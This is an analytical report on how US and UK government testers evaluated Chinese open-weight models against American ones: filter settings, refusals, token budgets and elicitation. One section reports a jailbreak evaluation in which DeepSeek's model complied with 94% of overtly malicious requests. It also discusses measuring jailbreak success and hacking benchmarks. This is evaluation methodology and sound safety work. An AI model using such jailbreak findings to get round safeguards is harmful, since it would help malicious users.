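CAISI did not mention filters or refusals when it published its DeepSeek V4 Pro results in May 2026. However, that evaluation and the GLM-5.2 assessment share eight benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's scores on all eight agree to within rounding. CAISI probably used the same runs both times, which would mean that GPT-5.5's filters were off in May too. There is no similar evidence for Opus 4.6, which CAISI also compared with V4 Pro. In July, UK AISI and CAISI stated that they ran the American models in their Kimi K3 tests with filters off.

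### When an open-weight model refuses

A downloaded model can still refuse tasks, but UK AISI found in its July 2026 comparison that refusals were a minor problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but attempted them after a small number of retries.

Because the refusals clustered in reverse engineering, both simple ways of scoring them would have distorted the result. Counting them as failures would have made V4 Pro look bad at reverse engineering when it had not tried. Dropping the refused tasks would have given reverse engineering less weight in V4 Pro's score than in other models' scores. Repeating the tasks avoids both problems but can slightly inflate the score. If a model gets stuck on a task and only then refuses, it gets another attempt, whereas a more compliant model would have failed. UK AISI does not give the number of refusals,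 but "occasionally" suggests that any such advantage was small.

The larger uncertainty is whether the closed models in that comparison had their filters on, which UK AISI does not state. If filters were on and blocked some tasks, the closed models were more capable than their scores show, and the true lag is longer than the published 4 to 7 months. UK AISI has had access to versions of some closed models with different filter settings, and it tested with filters off in the joint Kimi K3 assessment the same month, so it may well have tested these models with filters off too.

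### The 2025 DeepSeek jailbreak comparison

Testers can compare models' capabilities under the same conditions by removing the filters. To compare safeguards, they must first decide whether to compare two models or two products, because a hosted product may have several filters while downloaded weights come with none.

The best-known example is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. NIST announced that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under the jailbreak, compared with 8% for "U.S. reference models". NIST did not specify in its announcement which American models the 8% covers or whether their filters were on.

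Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights and did not use the developers' APIs. That may be true of the DeepSeek models, but it is very unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, two of the American models in the evaluation, because their developers have not released the weights. CAISI would normally have had to use a hosted service for those two, where filters could have been on or off. Based on this public account, the 94% figure for DeepSeek probably describes a bare model, while the 8% figure for the American models could describe bare models, products or a mixture.

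Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an American model complies with 40% of jailbroken requests without its filter, and the filter stops four fifths of those, so the product complies with 8%. The same filter around R1-0528 would cut its rate from 94% to about 19%. DeepSeek's rate is a little over twice the American one whether both are tested without the filter (94% against 40%) or with it (19% against 8%). But if a bare DeepSeek model is compared with a filtered American product, DeepSeek's rate is almost twelve times as high (94% against 8%).

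OpenAI's gpt-oss could help separate the effect of training from that of filters, because it is open-weight and CAISI could have run it without any filter. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three complied with none. If CAISI did run it without a filter, DeepSeek's model complied far more often than another unfiltered model, and filters could not explain most of the difference. This argument fails if the 8% leaves out gpt-oss.

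The case for testing DeepSeek's weights without a filter is that many people use them that way. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A downloaded model has no filter unless the user adds one, and a criminal has no reason to. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the original R1, that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because local copies lack a "risk control system", and it advises developers who build services on these models to add comparable protection.

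But the same paper also supports the case against the comparison, because some of DeepSeek's users do encounter a filter. The company tested models by combining unsafe questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports overall rejection rates of 79.8% for R1 and 87.3% for OpenAI's o1, and attributes these high rates to both models' reliance on their risk control systems. The two products are fairly close on those figures. The figures don't refute CAISI's 94%, since DeepSeek was testing its own product, with different requests and an earlier version of R1. But they make it unlikely that a user of DeepSeek's own service would have seen the same 94% rate.

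People can also use an open-weight model through another company's servers. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through one such service, OpenRouter, within four weeks of its release. Whether a filter applied to those queries depended on the host. CAISI later warned in its GLM-5.2 report that tests through Z.ai's, DeepSeek's or other companies' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

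In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects more broadly that CAISI presented a difference between open and closed models as a fault of DeepSeek's, since open models generally have fewer layers of protection. He complains that CAISI did not test open models such as Llama and Mistral, but he overlooks gpt-oss, an open model that was in the evaluation. He also has a stake in the argument, because he makes uncensored models himself. Elsewhere in the essay he calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he offers no measurements. If he is right, gpt-oss probably wasn't part of the 8%, and the comparison is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's training than it seems.

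If the concern is deliberate misuse, the bare weights are the right thing to test, because an attacker can choose the least protected route. A company building a customer service chatbot can put its own filter around an open-weight model, so it should test the whole system it intends to run. Comparing how reliably developers trained their models to refuse requires turning filters off on both sides. The 94% and 8% figures are a valid comparison of that training only if CAISI had turned off the American filters.

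In its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models from their weights, without filters, and compared them with American products that had filters. It described both configurations and said it chose them to match how people would use each model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and filters may account for part of that difference. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models in the test. The second difference is much better evidence about training, because none of the Chinese models had filters that could explain it.

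The cyber part of those safeguard tests had only 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. If a model answered none of them, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 10%. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks, which were not framed as malicious or unauthorised. Low compliance on the 30 requests therefore shows little about how a model will respond to dangerous requests that look like ordinary security research.

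A model can also respond without giving a useful answer. CAISI measured how much relevant detail GLM-5.2's answers contained and found that the best of 30 public jailbreaks tended to reduce the detail in its answers to malicious cyber requests. A test that counted only whether the model responded would have missed this. The biology test also measured detail, but not accuracy, so a confident, detailed wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one.

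## How much does a short test with little tuning miss?

A model with its filters off can still score badly because the testers haven't worked out how to use it well. They can only learn this by changing prompts, tools and settings and measuring what happens. In a test that lasts a week or two, they can't try many changes.

### Elicitation as an experiment

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK's AISI standardised elicitation work across its teams. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers may therefore have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

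Testers begin with a baseline, such as the model's score with their existing prompt and tools, and choose how they will analyse the results. They then run a small pilot to look for major failures. For example, a model might score zero on tasks it could have done because it writes commands in a format the test software can't read. After fixing such faults, they look for improvements. They might ask the model to plan or reason step by step, give it a command line, or have it produce several answers and choose the best. They record what didn't help as well as what did, so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

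Testers also need to tune on different tasks from the ones they report results on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the last 20–30% unseen until they have finished tuning. The paper comes from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its advice builds on CAISI's draft US guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is preliminary and voluntary.

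NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit large sets of tasks better than the small ones that governments often use. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so the final score would depend on 8 to 12 of them. One of CAISI's mathematics tests has 30 problems, which would leave 6 to 9 for the final score, each worth 11 to 17 percentage points. Testers can avoid such a small final set by tuning on other material and saving the whole test for the end. That is easier in mathematics, where old competition papers are plentiful, than in browser hacking.

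### Five to twenty times the training compute

According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in the computing power used to train it. AISI does not name the research, but the figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). That paper reviewed published results on techniques such as tool use, prompting and agent software, and converted each improvement into a common unit.

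Suppose developers train a model with an amount of compute $C$, and a technique then raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. If a model without the technique would need compute $C'$ to reach $p^*$, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The fine-tuning therefore improved its scores on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

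Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. They ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds. They did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and they warned that a technique often helps only in one field. Some techniques were also expensive to use. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute, but made each answer cost about 200 times as much.

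These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 period, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their products. Step-by-step prompting had a gain of more than 9 on many tests in 2023, but current reasoning models work step by step without being asked. Readers also can't tell from a compute multiple how many points a test missed, because the same multiple might add 30 points on a hard test and 1 point on a test the model has nearly mastered.

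Newer estimates are scarce and hard to interpret. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) work through an example in which losses from a weak set-up multiply. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, it keeps only 63%. Using losses from public comparisons on SWE-Bench Verified, they get about 12% of a leading system's performance. However, they acknowledge that four of those comparisons, including the ones for agent software and for tools, also involve a change of model. Their calculation also treats the losses as independent, although a good choice in one setting can make up for a bad one in another.

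Gringras and Salahshoor also cite 2024 work by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. They say METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks. That work is also about two years old. The clearest measurement for a 2026 model in a government test is a two-sentence note in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

### The effect of one prompt on GLM-5.2

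GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three mathematics tests with Z.ai's prompt, and lost 5–10% without it. That is a large loss for a model that had got so few problems wrong. If the loss was 5 to 10 percentage points on each test, the model got at least twice as many problems wrong without the prompt, and about five to eight times as many on the test where it had scored 98.6%.

The loss is also large on the scale CAISI uses to compare models' overall capabilities, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. On the test where GLM-5.2 scored 95.5%, its odds were about 21 to 1. At 90.5%, they would have been about 9.5 to 1. If all the problems were equally hard, the difference would be about 140 points. The overall estimate would change by less, since CAISI calculates it from 15 benchmarks.

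CAISI does not explain why the prompt helped. Asking for an explanation may have improved the model's reasoning, though CAISI had already set the model's thinking to the maximum. The prompt may instead have made the final answer easier for the grading software to find. Testers could check by reading the answers that the software marked wrong. If many contained the right number in an unexpected place, the grading was at fault.

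In mathematics, it helped CAISI that Z.ai had published both a prompt and its own scores, which CAISI could try to reproduce. CAISI matched Z.ai's results on a science test and another mathematics test, which made a serious error in its set-up less likely. NAAIMES also recommends this check. But Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so CAISI could not do the same check for cyber, where a missed ability may matter most.

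Mathematics also leaves little room for further underestimation, because a model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points from better elicitation. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language, so better elicitation could in principle add up to 58 points, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it would add. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

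### How long testers spend

In its first year, UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, which it described as an ideal that it was still working towards:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Add elicitation by hand for the particular model, new attack strategies and some expert testing | One to two weeks |
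| Elevated | Add full expert testing, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Under this scheme, a model gets custom elicitation only if the light tests produce a concerning or surprising result. A model that scores badly because of a poor set-up may never get the elicitation that would reveal its ability. Suppose an institute looks more closely at any model that solves at least half of the test tasks. A model that solves 45% with the standard prompt, but could solve 65% with a better one, would not get that closer look. UK AISI lists this kind of false negative among its open questions.

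The published reports on tests of Chinese models came out between one and about five weeks after the models' release. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release on 6 November 2025, but it did the testing that November, so the testing took at most 25 days. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July 2026, 22 days after release, but the report cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it at least 31 days after release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release.

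Those seven days had to cover setup, testing, analysis and writing, so there was little time for anything beyond UK AISI's light tier. The standard tier could have fit in the two longer periods. But for GLM-5.2, CAISI reports using a standard agent and the developer's mathematics prompt and recommended settings, and it doesn't mention any search for better ones. None of the three reports gives the number of staff or hours, so the dates show only how much time was available.

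Testing before release can be just as rushed. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the private tester Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of a model. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build custom agent software or rerun tests that failed.

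After a model's release, an institute can usually publish a quick result and keep working, and it can borrow prompts and tools that other users have found to work. But waiting makes the result less useful, because newer models may have overtaken the one it describes.

### One set-up for every model, or one for each?

Testers develop a standard set-up by trying things on the models they have at the time. They keep the prompt wording, tool formats and error messages that worked. A later model whose developer trained it on other formats may do worse with this set-up, even though every model gets the same treatment. Suppose testers try two prompts on two invented models:

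| Model | Score with prompt 1 | Score with prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 60 | 52 |
| Elm | 48 | 58 |

Cedar wins by 12 points if both models are tested with prompt 1, but Elm wins by 6 if both are tested with prompt 2. If each model is tested with the prompt that works better for it, Cedar wins by 2. The ranking of real models can also change with the test setup. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which the ranking of models on mathematics depended on settings such as the prompt format, the random seed and the hardware.

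Choosing the best prompt for each model removes this bias but introduces another, because testers rarely put the same effort into every model. Suppose a model's scores across prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of 3 prompts will beat a typical one by about 2.5 points, and the best of 30 by about 6. If testers try 30 prompts on a familiar model and 3 on a new one, the familiar model gains an advantage of more than 3 points. Testing on new tasks won't remove this advantage, since the better prompt does improve performance. A developer that publishes good advice or answers the testers' questions gives its model a similar advantage.

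CAISI's mathematics tests may have a small bias of this kind in favour of the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. CAISI does not mention looking for custom prompts for the American models, and GPT-5.5's scores match those CAISI published before GLM-5.2 came out. Opus 4.8 scored between 95.7% and 97.3%, so a better prompt could have added at most 4.3 points, but that would be enough to reverse GLM-5.2's narrow lead on two of the three tests.

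Custom tuning also makes it harder to compare models over time. An institute may have tested its older baseline models with an older set-up and less effort. If it tunes carefully for a new model but reuses the old scores, some of the apparent progress will come from the tuning. Retuning every old model would solve this but could take up all the time available for the new one. UK AISI says how much custom work to do on each model is a key question for its baselines, but does not answer it.

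NAAIMES wants testers to always grade every model the same way. It says whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the test's purpose, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. The purpose also affects how much tuning is enough. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A test with a plain prompt may be a fair guide to what a novice could do with a model, but not to what a hostile state could do.

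An institute comparing developers' models could publish two scores for each model, one with the standard set-up and one after a fixed amount of tuning, such as 20 prompts or three days of work. Readers could then see whether tuning changed the ranking. Fixed tuning would still favour models the staff already knew, but less than unlimited tuning would.

### Does UK AISI's test only "slightly" underestimate open models?

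UK AISI said its July 2026 set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, but it published no score from a tuned set-up to support this. "Slightly" is therefore a judgement, which readers have to check against other evidence.

UK AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. As a robustness check, it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. The matches stayed the same, so they did not depend on the small budget. But UK AISI did not report changing the prompts or tools to suit the open models, so the check doesn't show what such changes would have added.

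The mathematics prompt is evidence that a single change can raise GLM-5.2's score by 5 points or more, though there may be no equivalent change for hacking tests. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also differs between two official reports from July 2026. CAISI gave 21.4% in its report, and UK AISI and CAISI gave 24% in their Kimi K3 assessment. The agencies did not explain the difference, which could come from chance, a change in the set-up or both.

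How much a few missed points matter depends on how far ahead the next closed model is. On the short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The next large improvement came in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, so even 10 more points would leave GLM-5.2 well behind it. The four-month figure could therefore still be right even if the tests underestimated GLM-5.2 by several points.

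The longer estimate, almost seven months, is less robust. It comes from simulated networks such as "The Last Ones", where UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If a better prompt or set of tools got it past that point often enough to match Opus 4.6, the estimated lag on this test would fall to four months.

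## How do token budgets and agent software decide the score?

A test of an AI agent usually ends when the model finishes the task, gives up or reaches its token budget. Pass-or-fail grading counts both giving up and reaching the budget as failures. The agent software also affects the score, because it controls what the model reads at each step and therefore how long the budget lasts.

### Reading a curve of success against tokens

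Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens used. Here are two invented models, Hazel and Rowan, tested with up to 10 million tokens per task:

| Tokens used per task | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 22% |
| 5 million | 41% | 36% |
| 10 million | 41% | 41% |

Both models score 41% with a budget of 10 million tokens. Hazel gained nothing from the last doubling, so another would probably add little. Rowan gained 5 points and was still improving when the test ended, so its 41% shows only how far it got with that budget. With a cap of 5 million, Hazel would have scored 5 points higher than Rowan.

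The slope at the cap puts a number on this. If $y(B)$ is the score at budget $B$, then

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Rowan's rate is $5/0.301 \approx 17$, and Hazel's is zero.

If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the test did not reach the model's limit. A score that levels off does not prove that the test reached it, because a cap on steps, a timeout or software that handles long transcripts badly can also stop the score from rising.

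### UK AISI's study of larger budgets

The most detailed public measurements of this effect come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), by five researchers at UK AISI. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and added earlier UK AISI results on two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models.

The testers changed the usual method in three ways. First, they raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt; the hacking tests had already allowed 50 or 100 million. Second, when the transcript of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model, so that a long attempt would not exceed the amount of text the model can read at once. Third, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, though the software stopped it if it kept giving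 essentially the same answer.

The team ran each task five times with feedback from the software on whether the model's answer was right, and five times without feedback. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that other evaluators typically use and the study's own cap. Dividing each rise by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets gives the figures per tenfold increase.

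| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Curves at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | The two oldest models flattened earliest |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Mostly flat |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six models still rising |
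| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | All six flat within the typical budget |
| 71 hacking puzzles | Not given | 50 million | Not given | Not given | All ten models still rising |
| "The Last Ones" | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Not given | Three of five models still rising |

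McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if its slope at the cap is at least 1 point per tenfold increase, which works out at 0.3 points for the last doubling.

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench looks small because the token budget rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores were rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath. If that rate continued, a budget of 100 million tokens would add about 9 points, but nobody has tested this. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous, since it corresponds to the longest time limit on any TerminalBench task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so many published scores probably understate performance by more than 1.3 points.

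Of the TerminalBench attempts in which the model received feedback but never produced a correct answer, 39% ended because it had used all its tokens. The others ended because it kept repeating an answer.

The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is much less certain. The team used only 12 problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems, and it varied so much between models that the published margin is ±11 points. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

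The hacking results matter most for government tests of released models. On the puzzles, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens, 20 times the 2.5 million that UK AISI allowed per attempt in its main comparison of open and closed models. On "The Last Ones", only the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

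### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets can understate newer models' abilities more than older ones'. On the hacking puzzles, newer models' scores tended to rise more steeply with extra tokens. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but no higher than 0.20 on the other three benchmarks they analysed this way. The finding is therefore well supported for hacking and some other long technical tasks, but not for every kind of test.

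Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On four of six benchmarks, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a tight cap is less of a problem on those tasks. But a tight cap can still stop a newer model before it solves a hard task that takes a long attempt. For example, an older model might solve 45 of 100 tasks with a small budget and 50 with a large one, while its successor solves 50 with the small budget and 70 with the large one. The measured improvement would be 5 points with the small budget and 20 points with the large one.

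A tight token cap could therefore make a country's or company's lag look shorter than it is, if the leading model would have gained more from extra tokens than the model behind it. The study can't show whether this happens with Chinese models, because all 12 models it tested were closed-weight and didn't include GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

The study is also limited by its use of one simple ReAct agent, since a flat curve might start rising again with better software. The team chose simple methods on purpose and regards its results as a conservative lower bound. The team used a language model to detect when answers had become repetitive, and this check may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

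### A second try can matter more than a larger budget

Many published tests allow only one answer per attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit again, scores rose on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, this change to the agent software raised the score about 50 times as much as nearly doubling the token budget did.

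Extra submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and the team found no significant effect from feedback on the other three benchmarks. Feedback is realistic for hacking, because attackers can usually see whether their code worked, but less so for expert questions, where a user may have no way to check the answer.

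The scores without feedback may also be too high. The team counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, but a real user would have to know which one to keep. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among several fresh attempts. The study compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, and counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the cap, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Short attempts work less well when a model has to explore a software project before it can start on the solution. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short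 attempts than with one long one.

### What counts as a token?

Two equal token caps can allow very different amounts of work. At every step, an agent usually sends the model the whole transcript so far, so a 5,000-token file that the model opens at step 3 may go through the model another 50 times by step 53. Hosting services can store the results of processing earlier text (caching) and charge much less when that text is sent again.

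CAISI takes this into account with a weighted count. If $O$ is the number of output tokens, $U$ the number of unique input tokens and $I$ the total input including repeats, the weighted total is

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I.$$

Each new input token counts as 0.25 the first time the model reads it, because it belongs to both $U$ and $I$, and as 0.02 each time after that. The weights resemble some commercial prices. In the price list that CAISI used in May 2026, OpenAI charged 17% as much for new input to GPT-5.4 mini as for output, and about 2% as much for cached input.

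CAISI set the cap at 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified, and at 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, its set of hacking puzzles. Consider an attempt with 200,000 output tokens, 300,000 unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens:

$$200{,}000 + 0.23 \times 300{,}000 + 0.02 \times 20{,}000{,}000 = 669{,}000.$$

This attempt would use up its token budget on SWE-Bench Verified but have a third left on PortBench. Simply counting every token the model read and wrote gives a total of 20.2 million.

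Real sessions can be just as repetitive. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach logged 115 requests to Kimi K3 through Anthropic's coding software. The model read 13.64 million tokens, 12.95 million of them from the cache, and wrote 82,307 tokens. If the uncached tokens were all new text, the weighted total is about 514,000, and the plain count of 13.7 million is 27 times as large.

UK AISI appears to use a plain count, which includes repeated tokens. McFadyen and colleagues say their budgets cover all input, output and reasoning tokens, but do not mention repeats. UK AISI's published costs for "The Last Ones" are stronger evidence. It estimated that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens of new input would cost $174, and even 100 million cached tokens would cost $1.45. Prices may have fallen by July, but the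 estimate makes sense only if almost all of the tokens were repeats.

The token mix in Dubach's session gives a rough way to compare the two institutes' caps:

| Test | Official cap | Approximate plain count | Approximate weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 2.5 million plain | 2.5 million | 94,000 |
| CAISI, SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000 weighted | 13 million | 500,000 |
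| CAISI, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1 million weighted | 27 million | 1 million |
| UK AISI, short tasks with a larger budget | 50 million plain | 50 million | 1.9 million |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | 100 million plain | 100 million | 3.7 million |

The mix varies with the model, the software and the length of the attempt, so these conversions could be very inaccurate. Still, UK AISI's 2.5 million tokens for a short task is probably a much smaller budget than CAISI's 1 million for its hacking puzzles.

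### Why CAISI's SWE-Bench scores are low

CAISI lists prompts, agent software and token budgets as likely reasons for its low SWE-Bench Verified scores, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

The UK study suggests that the budget may not be the main reason. CAISI's cap is worth about 13 million plain tokens in a session like Dubach's, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly rose when the budget went from 16 to 30 million. But SWE-Bench Pro is a different set of tasks, and a model that writes long chains of reasoning would use up CAISI's budget much sooner. Writing 400,000 tokens of reasoning on one bug would use 80% of the cap. CAISI set GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro to maximum thinking, which makes long reasoning more likely.

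The agent software could easily account for several points. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 14 points when models could submit more than once, and CAISI does not state how many submissions it allowed on SWE-Bench Verified. Other evaluators would likely report higher scores for the same model if they allowed more retries or used software written for fixing bugs.

Outsiders often can't check how the token budget and other test settings affected a score, because evaluators don't report them. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks in their study. The token budget was missing from 42 of them, and the number of answers a model could submit was missing from 28.

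A test set-up distorts comparisons between models if it lowers some scores more than others. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and Opus 4.8 at 87%. If its set-up lowered GLM-5.2's score by 8 points and Opus 4.8's by 2, the true gap would be 6 points, not 12. CAISI has not published scores with a second agent or a larger token budget that would show whether the set-up affected the two models differently.

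### When an equal cap is unequal treatment

CAISI used equal token budgets in its V4 Pro evaluation, but models differ in how many tokens they use at each step.

If every step adds $a$ tokens to the transcript and the model reads the whole transcript each time, the plain count after $n$ steps is about

$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose two models, Hazel and Rowan, can each solve a hacking task in 60 steps. Each model rereads its full transcript at every step, and those tokens count toward its total. Hazel adds 1,000 tokens to its transcript per step, so it needs 1.83 million in total. Rowan adds 2,000 because it writes longer explanations, so it needs 3.66 million. A cap of 2.5 million lets Hazel finish but stops Rowan after 49 steps, so Rowan fails a task it could have solved.

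Under this formula, the token count grows with the square of the number of steps, so small increases in the budget may achieve little. Doubling the budget allows only about 40% more steps. Summarising old text slows this growth, but the summary may leave out a password or file name that the model needs later.

Rowan's failure could be counted as a real weakness because extra tokens take time and money, but the price of a token varies widely between models. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $85 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For $85, an attacker could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or about 7 billion from V4 Pro. Equal token caps therefore put the cheaper models at a disadvantage if a government wants to know what an attacker with a fixed sum of money could do.

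CAISI's limit of 300 messages on ExploitBench creates a different bias, favoring models that do a lot in each message over those that work in small steps. No single cap is neutral, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Readers could then see whether the ranking changes with the budget, and could convert tokens into money if they care about cost.

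### Did Kimi K3 run out of tokens?

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", with a cap of 100 million tokens per run. One objection is that Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it hit the cap while still making progress.

Some evidence suggests that the model uses a lot of tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as slow and apparently "hungry for tokens". He adds that its published benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. He was writing while access was still patchy. Willison (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Both can be true, because a model can use fewer tokens than its predecessor and still use more than its American rivals. Neither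 observation is about UK AISI's test or its cap.

The joint assessment gives Kimi K3's average step at the 100-million-token cap but not its progress along the way, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped. One of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. Knowing how many of those nine used all their tokens wouldn't answer the question, because a stuck agent can keep trying until its budget runs out. GLM-5.2's curve shows that it stalled with tokens left, so a somewhat larger budget would probably not have helped it much.

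Kimi K3 would plausibly have got further with more tokens, since three of the five models in the UK study were still improving at 100 million tokens. A larger token cap might also narrow the gap to the leading American models on this test, because they averaged 28.5 steps and could gain at most 3.5, while Kimi K3 could gain up to 15.

The token cap is a poor explanation, though, for Kimi K3's other weak result, its failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task. If the institutes kept CAISI's usual limit of 300 messages, using more tokens per message would not have ended the model's attempts any sooner.

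UK AISI's check on budgets is evidence against the broader complaint that its caps are unfair to open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models on short tasks when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task. The closed models in the UK study were still improving at 50 million, so the open models probably gained about as much from the larger budget as the closed models they matched. But the check did not include Kimi K3 or a larger budget on "The Last Ones". UK AISI could test the objection directly by publishing Kimi K3's average step at 50, 100 and 200 million tokens.

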